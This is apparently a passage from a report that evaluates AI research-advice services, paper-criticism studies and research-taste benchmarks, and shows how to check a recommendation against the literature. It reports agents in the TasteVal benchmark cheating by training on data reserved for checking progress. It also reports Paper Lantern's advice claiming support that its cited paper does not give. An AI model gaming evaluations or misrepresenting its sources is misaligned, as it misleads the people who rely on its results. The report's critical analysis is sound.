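Omakase's clear lead is in actionability, which participants rated by how much they agreed that a response "suggests concrete actions I can take". Omakase is designed to suggest actions and the reports are not, so a large gap is unsurprising. The rating also doesn't measure whether the actions are good ones, so a suggestion to adopt an unsuitable baseline would score just as well.

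None of the three studies tested whether the suggestions worked. Participants in the final study rated the suggestions before they could have tried them, and Siangliulue and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow projects over time. The nearest thing to a reported benefit is one participant's comment that the system's questions had kept them from "overclaiming things".

### Better criticism from related papers

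Part of giving good advice is spotting what a project lacks. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, planted flaws in language-processing papers, for example by removing a comparison with an important baseline. They then asked models to name the paper's main limitations. In a second round, the models also received extracts from five related papers found through Semantic Scholar. Experts checked 100 examples to see whether the models had identified the planted flaw:

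| System | Without related papers | With related papers | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.9% | 61.9% | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.8% | 43.7% | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.7% | 37.2% | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.5% | 35.4% | 3.9 |
| MARG (several agents using GPT-4o mini) | 54.8% | 72.5% | 17.7 |

Human reviewers found 82 percent of the flaws. All these models date from 2024, so the gains matter more than the levels.

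Xu and colleagues also tested real conference submissions with no planted weaknesses. Giving GPT-4o related papers raised experts' ratings of how sound its criticisms were from 2.84 to 3.97 out of 5. The overlap with the weaknesses listed by the conference's reviewers rose much less, from 15.9 to 18.8 percent. The related papers may have helped the model find valid problems that the reviewers missed, or they may have made its criticisms more convincing without making them more important.

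To test whether the content of the papers matters, the team retrieved 18 papers for each of 100 submissions and gave GPT-4o mini either the five most similar to the submission or the five least similar. The most similar five raised its soundness rating by 0.77 points, and the least similar five raised it by only 0.09. Relevant papers therefore account for nearly all of the gain. Even the least similar five were probably somewhat related, because they came from the same search.

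AI agents can get useful criticism and still produce weak research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to the open web. The agents had AI reviewers check their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the problems that the unpublished papers' authors later found. The agents added caveats but kept the same weak experiments. The original authors graded the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

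Kirgis and colleagues also found that the agents engaged only shallowly with the literature. The researchers did not test the agents without web access for comparison, so the study can't show whether the literature helped.

### One run with the papers and one without

Paper Lantern tested its own service in March 2026. A coding agent tried to improve the training of a small language model with about 7 million parameters. It made a change, trained the model for five minutes, kept the change if the result improved, and repeated this 100 times. A second agent did the same with access to Paper Lantern. Both could search the web, so the test measures what the service adds to ordinary search.

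The measure was loss, where lower is better:

| | Without Paper Lantern | With Paper Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Starting loss | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Best loss after 100 experiments | 0.556 | 0.553 |
| Improvement, as published | 3.67% | 4.05% |
| Loss after training the best version for two hours | 0.4624 | 0.4475 |

The arithmetic is correct. The losses in the table give improvements of 3.6 and 4.2 percent, which differ slightly from the published figures because of rounding. After the 100 experiments, the two best versions were only about 0.4 percent apart. The gap after two hours is 0.0149, or 3.2 percent of 0.4624, as Paper Lantern states.

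With a single run per condition, though, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the advice. A coding agent's choices are partly random, so a second run would try different ideas in a different order. If the service made no difference, the agent using it would still have an even chance of coming out ahead. The two-hour gap is larger, but it compares the same two winners, so it isn't a second test of the advice. The seller also designed the test and decided to publish it. The result shows that an agent can turn the service's suggestions into a working improvement, but it isn't enough to estimate the average benefit.

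Paper Lantern points out that its lead grew from 2.1 percent after one hour to 3.2 percent after two, and predicts larger gains with longer training and bigger models, but it tested neither. When Wen and colleagues retested optimizers, their advantages shrank as models grew, and the ranking sometimes changed during training.

The company also contradicts itself when explaining why the advice helped. In its main example, both agents halved the batch size, and the one without the service "failed" because it didn't know how to adjust the learning rate. Elsewhere in the same article, the company calls halving the batch size that agent's biggest win. The two agents also found several of the same improvements, including a common network component called SwiGLU and a change to weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small.

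### Nine programming tasks

In April, Paper Lantern published a follow-up on nine tasks closer to everyday software work. The same coding agent built a solution for each task with and without the service. Scores run from 0 to 1, except in the last row, which gives the correlation with human ratings.

| Task | Without | With | Gain | Main change suggested by the papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting contract clauses | 0.444 | 0.764 | 0.320 | Read only the relevant sections, then check each extract |
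| Extracting data from PDFs | 0.318 | 0.572 | 0.254 | Work section by section, then check against the source |
| Writing software tests | 0.625 | 0.870 | 0.245 | Aim each test at a specific possible bug |
| Classifying products | 0.505 | 0.666 | 0.161 | Show the model similar products that already have labels |
| Choosing examples for a prompt | 0.193 | 0.324 | 0.131 | Vary the examples so that rare categories appear |
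| Reviewing code | 0.351 | 0.395 | 0.044 | Review three times and keep problems found at least twice |
| Writing database queries | 0.650 | 0.690 | 0.040 | Write seven queries and pick the most common answer |
| Choosing the cheapest adequate model | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.017 | Test the choice on many splits of the data |
| Scoring summaries | 0.623 | 0.633 | 0.010 | Score each quality separately, several times |

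No task got worse, but the last two barely improved. Paper Lantern reports one score per condition and no margin of error, so gains of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance. Its headline figures, such as 80 percent for PDFs, are relative increases, which look larger when the starting score is low.

The comparison also can't show that the papers' ideas help more than extra computation alone. In six of the nine tasks, the improved solution called the model more often, for example to check its own extracts or repeat a review. The database solution made seven attempts per question, and the solution it was compared with might also have done better with seven. The extra calls may not matter to an engineer who can afford them, and the whole software-testing task cost less than a dollar.

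Some of the solutions built without the service were also weak. The one for PDFs cut out the middle of long documents, although the model could have read them whole. Many engineers would fix that without consulting a paper. Paper Lantern itself reports that the biggest gains came where the original approach was "structurally wrong".

The software-testing gain could be smaller for bugs that programmers make by accident, because the advice was aimed directly at the way the task was scored. The score was the share of deliberately inserted bugs that the tests caught, such as a "less than" sign changed to "less than or equal to". The advice was to list possible changes of this kind and write a test for each.

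That task is still a good example of transfer. The methods in the cited papers improved tests by running them and using the results, which the agent couldn't do. Paper Lantern suggested a version that only required reading the code, and it worked, although the papers included no test of it. The company has released the code for all nine tasks, so outsiders can repeat them.

### When the search finds the answer itself

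Mathematical proofs offer a cleaner comparison. In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a proof-writing AI system of the same name on 51 published results in applied mathematics, mostly about optimization. They changed only what the system could search, keeping the model and tasks the same. "Frozen" access covered the titles and abstracts of papers released before each task's cutoff date. A separate model graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

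| Access | Proof score (out of 100) | Complete proofs |
|---|---|---|
| No web | 70.28 | 18 of 51 (35%) |
| Frozen web | 75.16 | 20 of 51 (39%) |
| Full live web | 80.82 | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Full web access looks far better, but Miao and colleagues warn that it can lead the system to the published solutions. It also provides whole papers, while frozen access gives only abstracts, and a theorem in the body of an older paper would be legitimate help. The experiment can't separate these two causes of the nine extra proofs, but a fourth condition with the full text of papers from before the cutoff would.

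The frozen web is the fairer guide to advice on unsolved problems, because those have no answer to find. It raised the proof score by about five points but added only two complete proofs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The same danger affects tests of advice about methods. If a task uses a public dataset, the search may find a paper with a method already tuned on it. The agent will do well by copying that paper's settings, but no such paper will exist for a user's private data.

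### Can models tell which idea will work?

A search often turns up several plausible methods, and the system has to decide which to recommend. Most studies of this skill compare models' choices with experts' opinions, because running every proposed experiment would cost too much.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the AI safety research proposals that experts prefer. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and whose scorers felt confident. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the experts' favorite 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. Most other models' scores were hard to distinguish from guessing,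 including those of Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. It may also understate what both the researchers and the models can do. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and noted that the models had no web search. Safety proposals are unusually hard to judge because many concern risks from systems that don't exist yet, so the results may not carry over to a choice between two ways of compressing a model.

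Experts don't agree much in other fields either. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that scientists agreed on about 61 percent of paired judgments of ideas. A small model trained on scientists' preferences predicted biologists' choices 62 to 69 percent of the time, depending on whether the biologists were judging novelty, feasibility or probability. General-purpose models did worse. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), AI judges' rankings of proposals matched a human panel's less closely than individual reviewers' rankings did, even when the AI judges' scores were close to the panel's. That is a problem for a system that shows only its top few suggestions, because the ranking determines which ones the user sees.

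Asking several models may not help much, because their agreement may reflect a shared tendency. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had models choose between the next step a paper's authors recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. The models' preferences differed from the authors', and some of these differences appeared in several models.

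Other studies look for signs of success in later work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, then compared them with papers published in 2026. The models often took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approach. When experts rated the ideas without knowing which came from AI, the AI proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success. *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict which approaches will succeed, but it measures success by how fast a paper collects citations, and a popular method can still fail on a user's problem.

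The evidence is more encouraging when models can run experiments and learn from the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight new machine-learning problems. The models only chose experiments and interpreted them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Each model made six attempts per problem, with 40 hours on one graphics processor for each attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each problem by the 24 human experts they recruited.

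Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time an expert and a model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn know of no earlier benchmark that judges such choices by their results without also testing programming skill.

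TasteVal does not show that advice from papers helps, because no model was tested without internet access. It also scores the whole sequence of experiments, so a model can recover from a bad first choice, while a researcher who gets a single suggestion and has a month to try it can't. For now, models look more useful for running experiments than for judging untested ideas.

### A test that would settle the question

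Paper Lantern's experiment is a good starting point, since it measures a result and costs little. A convincing version would give the same coding agent four kinds of help:

| Condition | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only what the model learned in training |
| Web search | Ordinary search |
| Relevant papers | Ordinary search, plus advice from papers on the problem |
| Irrelevant papers | Ordinary search, plus equally specific advice from papers on other problems |

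The irrelevant papers serve as a placebo. Any advice gives the agent more text and may push it to try less familiar ideas, which could help even if the cited findings don't apply. If relevant and irrelevant advice work equally well, the content of the papers isn't the reason. Irrelevant advice might also waste the agent's time and make its results worse, so relevant advice should have to beat both the placebo and web search alone.

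Every condition needs the same budget, including the computing that the advice service uses to read papers. Finished solutions should also make the same number of model calls. For example, if one database solution gets seven attempts per question, the others should also get seven.

How many runs each condition needs depends on how much the results vary by chance. A common rule of thumb, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, is:

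**runs per condition = 16 × (spread between runs ÷ difference to detect)²**

Paper Lantern's improvements differed by 0.38 percentage points (4.05 minus 3.67). The number of runs needed to test that difference depends on the standard deviation, which measures how far individual runs typically fall from their average. Nobody has published the standard deviation for this task. The test would need 18 runs per condition if it were 0.4 points, and 111 if it were 1 point.

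With 18 runs, the whole test is feasible. One run of 100 five-minute experiments takes a little over eight hours of training, so 72 runs would take 600 hours, or 25 days on a single machine like the Apple computer that Paper Lantern used. The test would have to cover several different tasks, as TasteVal does, to support any conclusion about advice in general.

Jaffe and Sherburn's safeguards would also work in a test of advice. They wrote their problems from scratch and keep them private, so no search can find the solutions. The model that chooses experiments has no access to the final test data. They also check automatically for cheating, and the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. A test of advice should also give the agent that writes the code no indication of which condition it is in. Someone other than the seller should publish the plan, run the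 test, and report the results for every task.

A test with human researchers would be slower, because a suggestion may take months to improve a project. Omakase could write 12 suggestions for each project and send the researcher a random six. Months later, independent experts could check which of the 12 the researcher had carried out and whether each had improved the project. The six unsent suggestions would show how often researchers do what Omakase would have suggested without being told.

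## How can a recommendation be checked against the literature?

Checking a recommendation thoroughly can take longer than following it, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take seconds and continue only if the advice passes them. The steps below run roughly from quickest to slowest.

| Step | What to do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Resolve the identifier | Look up the arXiv number or DOI (a permanent number for a publication) and compare the title | An invented paper or a wrong number |
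| 2. Open the current version | Read the newest version and note its number | A corrected or withdrawn result |
| 3. Find the supporting passage | Search the full text for the method and the figure | A claim the paper never makes |
| 4. Compare the scope | Check which models, data and baselines the passage covers | A broader claim than the evidence allows |
| 5. Look for retractions | Check the arXiv comments, the journal's page and Retraction Watch | A paper that nobody should rely on |
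| 6. Search later papers that cite it | Look for retests and failures | A result that did not hold up |
| 7. Compare the setting with one's own | List the differences in size, data, hardware and training length | A result that may not transfer |
| 8. Run a small trial | Change one thing and repeat with several seeds | Whether the advice works here |

The first five steps usually take minutes. The next two can take an hour or more and require some knowledge of the field. The effort a trial takes depends on the task.

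### A rule for halving the batch size

In its March test, Paper Lantern advised an agent to divide the learning rate by the square root of 2 whenever the agent halved the batch size. It described this rule as "Validated for Muon optimizer up to 160M params". This advice is a good example to check because it combines a formula, a citation and a claim about where the formula works.

The identifier leads to a real paper, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* by Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022). An arXiv number begins with the year and month of the first submission, here 2205 for May 2022, before Muon existed. But authors can add experiments when they revise a paper, so the date alone doesn't rule out experiments with Muon.

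The text does. It derives rules for two optimizers, Adam and the older RMSprop, and its main text never mentions Muon. If the new batch is κ times the size of the old one (κ is 1/2 for halving), the rule for Adam is:

- **new learning rate = old learning rate × √κ**
- **new β1 = 1 − κ × (1 − old β1)**, and the same for β2
- **new ε = old ε ÷ √κ**

Adam keeps running averages of past gradients (the adjustments computed from each batch) and of their squares. The settings β1 and β2 control how slowly those averages change, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

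The square root comes from assuming that gradients are mostly noise. Halving the batch makes the noise √2 times as large. Adam divides each step by its estimate of the gradient's size, so the useful part of the step shrinks by a factor of √2. Dividing the learning rate by √2 shrinks it again, to half its original size. But the same data now provides twice as many steps, so the total progress and the total random drift are both unchanged.

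The rule therefore predicts the same result from the same amount of data. In large-scale tests by Malladi and colleagues, small-batch and large-batch models ended up within 1.5 percent of each other in accuracy on images and within 0.5 in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on text. If a computer processes data equally fast at both batch sizes, a five-minute experiment covers the same amount of data either way, so the cited paper gives no reason to expect a gain from halving the batch.

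When the agent asked for details, Paper Lantern added a formula for β2 that raises the old value to the power of the new batch size divided by the old one. The formula matches, down to the notation, one that Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*. The 2022 paper writes its rule differently, though the two formulas give almost the same number. The papers differ more on the learning rate. When Marek and colleagues tuned Adam on a model with 30 million parameters, going from a batch size of 1 to 1,024 required a learning rate about 3 times as high, whereas the square-root rule gives 32 times. Spread evenly over the ten doublings, a factor of 3 is only about 12 percent per doubling.

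Suppose an engineer uses Adam with the settings in the second column and halves the batch:

| Setting | Before | Malladi and colleagues | Paper Lantern | Marek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00071 | 0.00071 | about 0.0009 |
| β1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | not mentioned | 0.9 |
| β2 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.9747 | 0.9747 |
| ε | 0.00000001 | 0.000000014 | not mentioned | no rule |

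Paper Lantern's advice seems to combine the learning rate from one paper with the β2 formula from a second paper, which rejects the first paper's learning-rate rule. The advice cites only the first paper.

The second paper better supports trying a smaller batch. Marek and colleagues trained their small model with four optimizers, including Muon, on a fixed amount of data, and all four did best at the smallest batch size. A badly chosen learning rate also did less harm with small batches, so the exact rule may not have mattered much to the agent. Paper Lantern's list of the papers it cited during the run doesn't include this one.

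### What later work found about Muon

The sixth step leads to *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026), co-written by the lead author of the 2022 paper. Dang, Wen and Malladi applied the 2022 paper's approach to Muon and found that the learning rate should instead change in direct proportion to the batch size, so halving the batch would mean halving the learning rate. A second approach, which minimizes a theoretical limit on how far training can fall short, did give the square-root rule.

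Dang and colleagues found that neither rule worked reliably. They tuned a language model at a batch size of 128K tokens and then increased the batch. At 1M tokens and above, both rules did worse than leaving the settings unchanged. In image classification, however, the square-root rule nearly matched full retuning. They conclude that no principled rule for Muon works consistently across settings.

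This is a reason for doubt but not a refutation, because they tested only increases, while the agent went down from 64K to 16K. The paper came out in October, seven months after Paper Lantern's test, so the service couldn't have used it. Dang and colleagues still list the 2022 rule among the published ones for Adam-type optimizers. That suggests nobody has withdrawn it, though a retraction database would be a more direct check.

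The claim about Muon may come from another paper that the service retrieved. Dang and colleagues name two 2026 works that prescribe square-root scaling for Muon, by Shulgin and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues. Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka (2025), in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, trained a language model with 160 million parameters, which matches the figure in the advice. But they used square-root scaling with Muon for image models and tuned the language model without that scaling, so if this is the source, the advice misreports it. Paper Lantern also cited the paper by Qiu and colleagues during the run, which tested Muon, but its smallest model had 190 million parameters. None of these papers is a confirmed source, and the published answer quotes no passage that would help a user trace the claim.

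The agent's model is small enough that a trial can settle the learning rate. An engineer could halve the batch size and try four learning rates: the original, and the original divided by 1.12, 1.41 and 2. With the original batch size as a control and three seeds for each version, this would take 15 runs, or 75 minutes at five minutes each.

### A 3.5 percent gain that depends on the version

Paper Lantern's other main example, its recommendation of AdaGC, passes the early steps easily. AdaGC prevents sudden jumps in loss during training by tracking the typical gradient size for each block of parameters and scaling down any gradient well above it. The recommendation included a promise of a "3.5% perplexity improvement on Llama-2 7B".

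The first version of *AdaGC* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) contains that figure. Perplexity on WikiText, a standard test set, fell by 3.5 percent, from 21.173 to 20.434. This is the most favorable of several results for the same model. Perplexity on the validation data fell by 2.1 percent, and accuracy on LAMBADA, another test, rose by 0.14 points, with a margin of error of 0.70.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so percentage changes in the two aren't comparable. AdaGC's 3.5 percent reduction in WikiText perplexity corresponds to a drop in loss of about 1.2 percent, and it can't be compared directly with the 3.2 percent lower loss in Paper Lantern's own two-hour test.

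A later version of the paper gives the agent less reason to expect a gain. Wang and colleagues report these average accuracies on nine standard tests:

| Model and optimizer | Ordinary clipping | AdaGC | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, AdamW | 49.69% | 51.01% | 1.32 |
| Llama-2 1.3B, AdamW | 46.32% | 46.33% | 0.01 |
| Llama-2 1.3B, Muon | 47.04% | 47.18% | 0.14 |

The agent was training a model of about 7 million parameters, partly with Muon, so the last row is the closest match. In that test, the loss never jumped suddenly with either method, so AdaGC had little to fix.

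The recommended settings also changed. In the first version, AdaGC scales down gradients above 1.05 times the running average and uses a smoothing value of 0.98. The team chose both values on a very small Llama model. The later version uses 1.04 and 0.99, chosen on the 7B model. It also reports that AdaGC works best when switched on after 100 training steps, but the agent switched it on after 50.

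The later version cites work from 2026, so it may not have existed when Paper Lantern ran its test in March. The advice quoted its source accurately, but anyone who receives it today should start from the newer settings and expect less than 3.5 percent.

### How automated checkers work

Software can do the first few steps of this check. A typical checker splits an answer into claims, looks up each cited paper in an index, and retrieves its abstract or full text. It picks out the passages closest to each claim and uses a model to classify them as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not addressing it.

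In *CiteLLM*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built these steps into an editor for writing papers. When a writer selects a sentence, the tool searches preprint collections, confirms that each candidate paper exists and compares the sentence with the paper's full text. It shows the three best-matching paragraphs with reasons, so the writer can judge them.

The team tested the tool on 40 sentences, with five references for each. Human experts and GPT-5 separately judged whether the references were relevant and supported the sentence. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

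| Source of the references | Real references | Accepted by experts | Accepted by GPT-5 | Rejected by experts but accepted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteLLM | 200 | 168 | 175 | at least 7 of 32 |
| Google Scholar | 200 | 128 | 147 | at least 19 of 72 |
| ChatGPT with web access | 148 | 125 | 136 | at least 11 of 23 |

The last column follows from the totals. If GPT-5 accepted 19 more references than the experts did, it must have accepted at least 19 that they rejected. GPT-5 therefore accepted at least a fifth of the references the experts rejected from every source, and nearly half of those from ChatGPT. The samples are small, and experts can be wrong too, but a model's approval is not enough when a mistake would have serious consequences.

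Another system, *ReCite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), checks citations and also looks for missing ones. It uses a small model trained to find the places in a draft that need a citation, search Semantic Scholar, and compare each candidate's title, abstract and other details with the claim. If nothing fits, the model rewrites the query and tries again.

On 200 paragraphs with their citations removed, ReCite scored 89.7 out of 100 for finding where the citations belonged, but only 39.2 when it also had to name the right paper. More lenient scoring raised the second figure to 55.1. The best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 33.1 on the strict measure. These scores combine searching with checking, and the answer key is the paper that the human authors cited, although others might support the claim equally well. The strict score therefore doesn't mean that ReCite's check fails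 61 percent of the time.

ReCite could probably catch the error about Muon, because it reads abstracts and the 2022 paper's abstract names only RMSprop and Adam. ReCite couldn't confirm the formula for β2, which appears only in the body of the paper.

Even a checker that never misread a passage couldn't determine whether the advice is good, because it only compares a claim with a text. If a paper reports a large gain over a badly tuned baseline, the passage supports the claim and the checker will approve it. The passage also doesn't describe the user's model, data or budget, so the comparison can't show whether the result will transfer. A perfect checker would approve the 3.5 percent claim about AdaGC and reject the claim about Muon, yet the agent followed both recommendations and reported an improvement each time.

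### What a system should record

Most of the work in the batch-size example was tracing each part of the advice to its source paper. The system could have saved those sources when it wrote the answer. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that checking a claim should take far less effort than generating it. They give the example of an AI-written paper that claimed to make training more efficient, although its own experiments used 23 percent more computation. Reviewers spent hours going through code and logs to work out what had happened.

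Rasheed and colleagues propose that a system store four things for each claim:

- the source, with its identifier, the exact excerpt and the time of retrieval
- each reasoning step between the source and the claim, and the model that produced it
- the claim itself and its position in the answer
- labeled links that show whether a source supports the claim, contradicts it, refines it or is a prerequisite for it

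For preprints, the record should also include the version number. This is how part of such a record might look for the batch-size advice, with the later evidence added:

| Claim | Source and passage | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Divide Adam's learning rate by √2 | Malladi and colleagues, rule for Adam | supports |
| Divide Adam's learning rate by √2 | Marek and colleagues, tuning results | contradicts |
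| Adjust β2 with the power formula | Marek and colleagues, formula for β2 | supports |
| The rule is validated for Muon up to 160M parameters | none | none |
| The rule works for Muon | Dang and colleagues, batches of 1M tokens and above | contradicts |

A user could spot a missing source in seconds. A program could also detect it and withhold the claim until the system found support.

Rasheed and colleagues also define four measures of how easy an answer is to check:

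- **coverage = claims with a complete trail to a source ÷ all claims**
- **soundness = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations**
- **contradiction transparency = conflicts the answer reports ÷ conflicts among its sources**
- **audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to check a claim**

Paper Lantern's advice cited the 2022 paper for three claims: the learning-rate rule, the β2 formula and the validation for Muon. The first two hold for Adam, if one accepts the slightly different β2 formula, so soundness is 2/3. If the service also retrieved the paper by Marek and colleagues, it didn't report a conflict over the learning rate, so contradiction transparency is 0/1.

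The third measure counts only conflicts among the papers that the system found, so the score doesn't drop when the system misses a negative result. The proposal also relies on a model to score how strongly each passage supports a claim, so the record can contain the same errors that automated checkers make. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the benefits with a constructed example, not an experiment, so it remains unproven how much time such records would save.

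### When checking is worth the cost

A check is worth making when:

**chance that it prevents a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the check**

Paper Lantern's agent could test a suggestion in five minutes and undo it if it was bad. An hour of reading would have taken as long as 12 experiments, so it made sense to try the idea first.

An engineer who plans to train a model for a week on 64 graphics processors has more reason to check. At an assumed $2 per processor per hour, the run costs about $21,500. If an hour of checking costs $100, it pays for itself when it has more than a 0.5 percent chance of preventing a wasted run. In Jeong's biomedical test, between one in ten and one in six citations pointed to the wrong paper. Most wrong citations may be harmless, but at those rates, if one in ten of them led to a wasted run that a check would have prevented, the chance of preventing one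 would be at least 1 percent.

Some mistakes don't show up in a short trial. A training method can look good for five minutes and become unstable after a day. Someone considering a change to a medical treatment can't just try it and see. In such cases, the search for later failures should come before any trial, even though it takes longer.

When an agent tries many ideas, most of the reading can wait until the end. Paper Lantern's agent drew on 25 papers, and checking them all at 20 minutes each would take more than eight hours. The company's summary lists 12 techniques that improved the result. Checking only those would take about four hours and would be worth doing before anyone used the settings for a much larger model.
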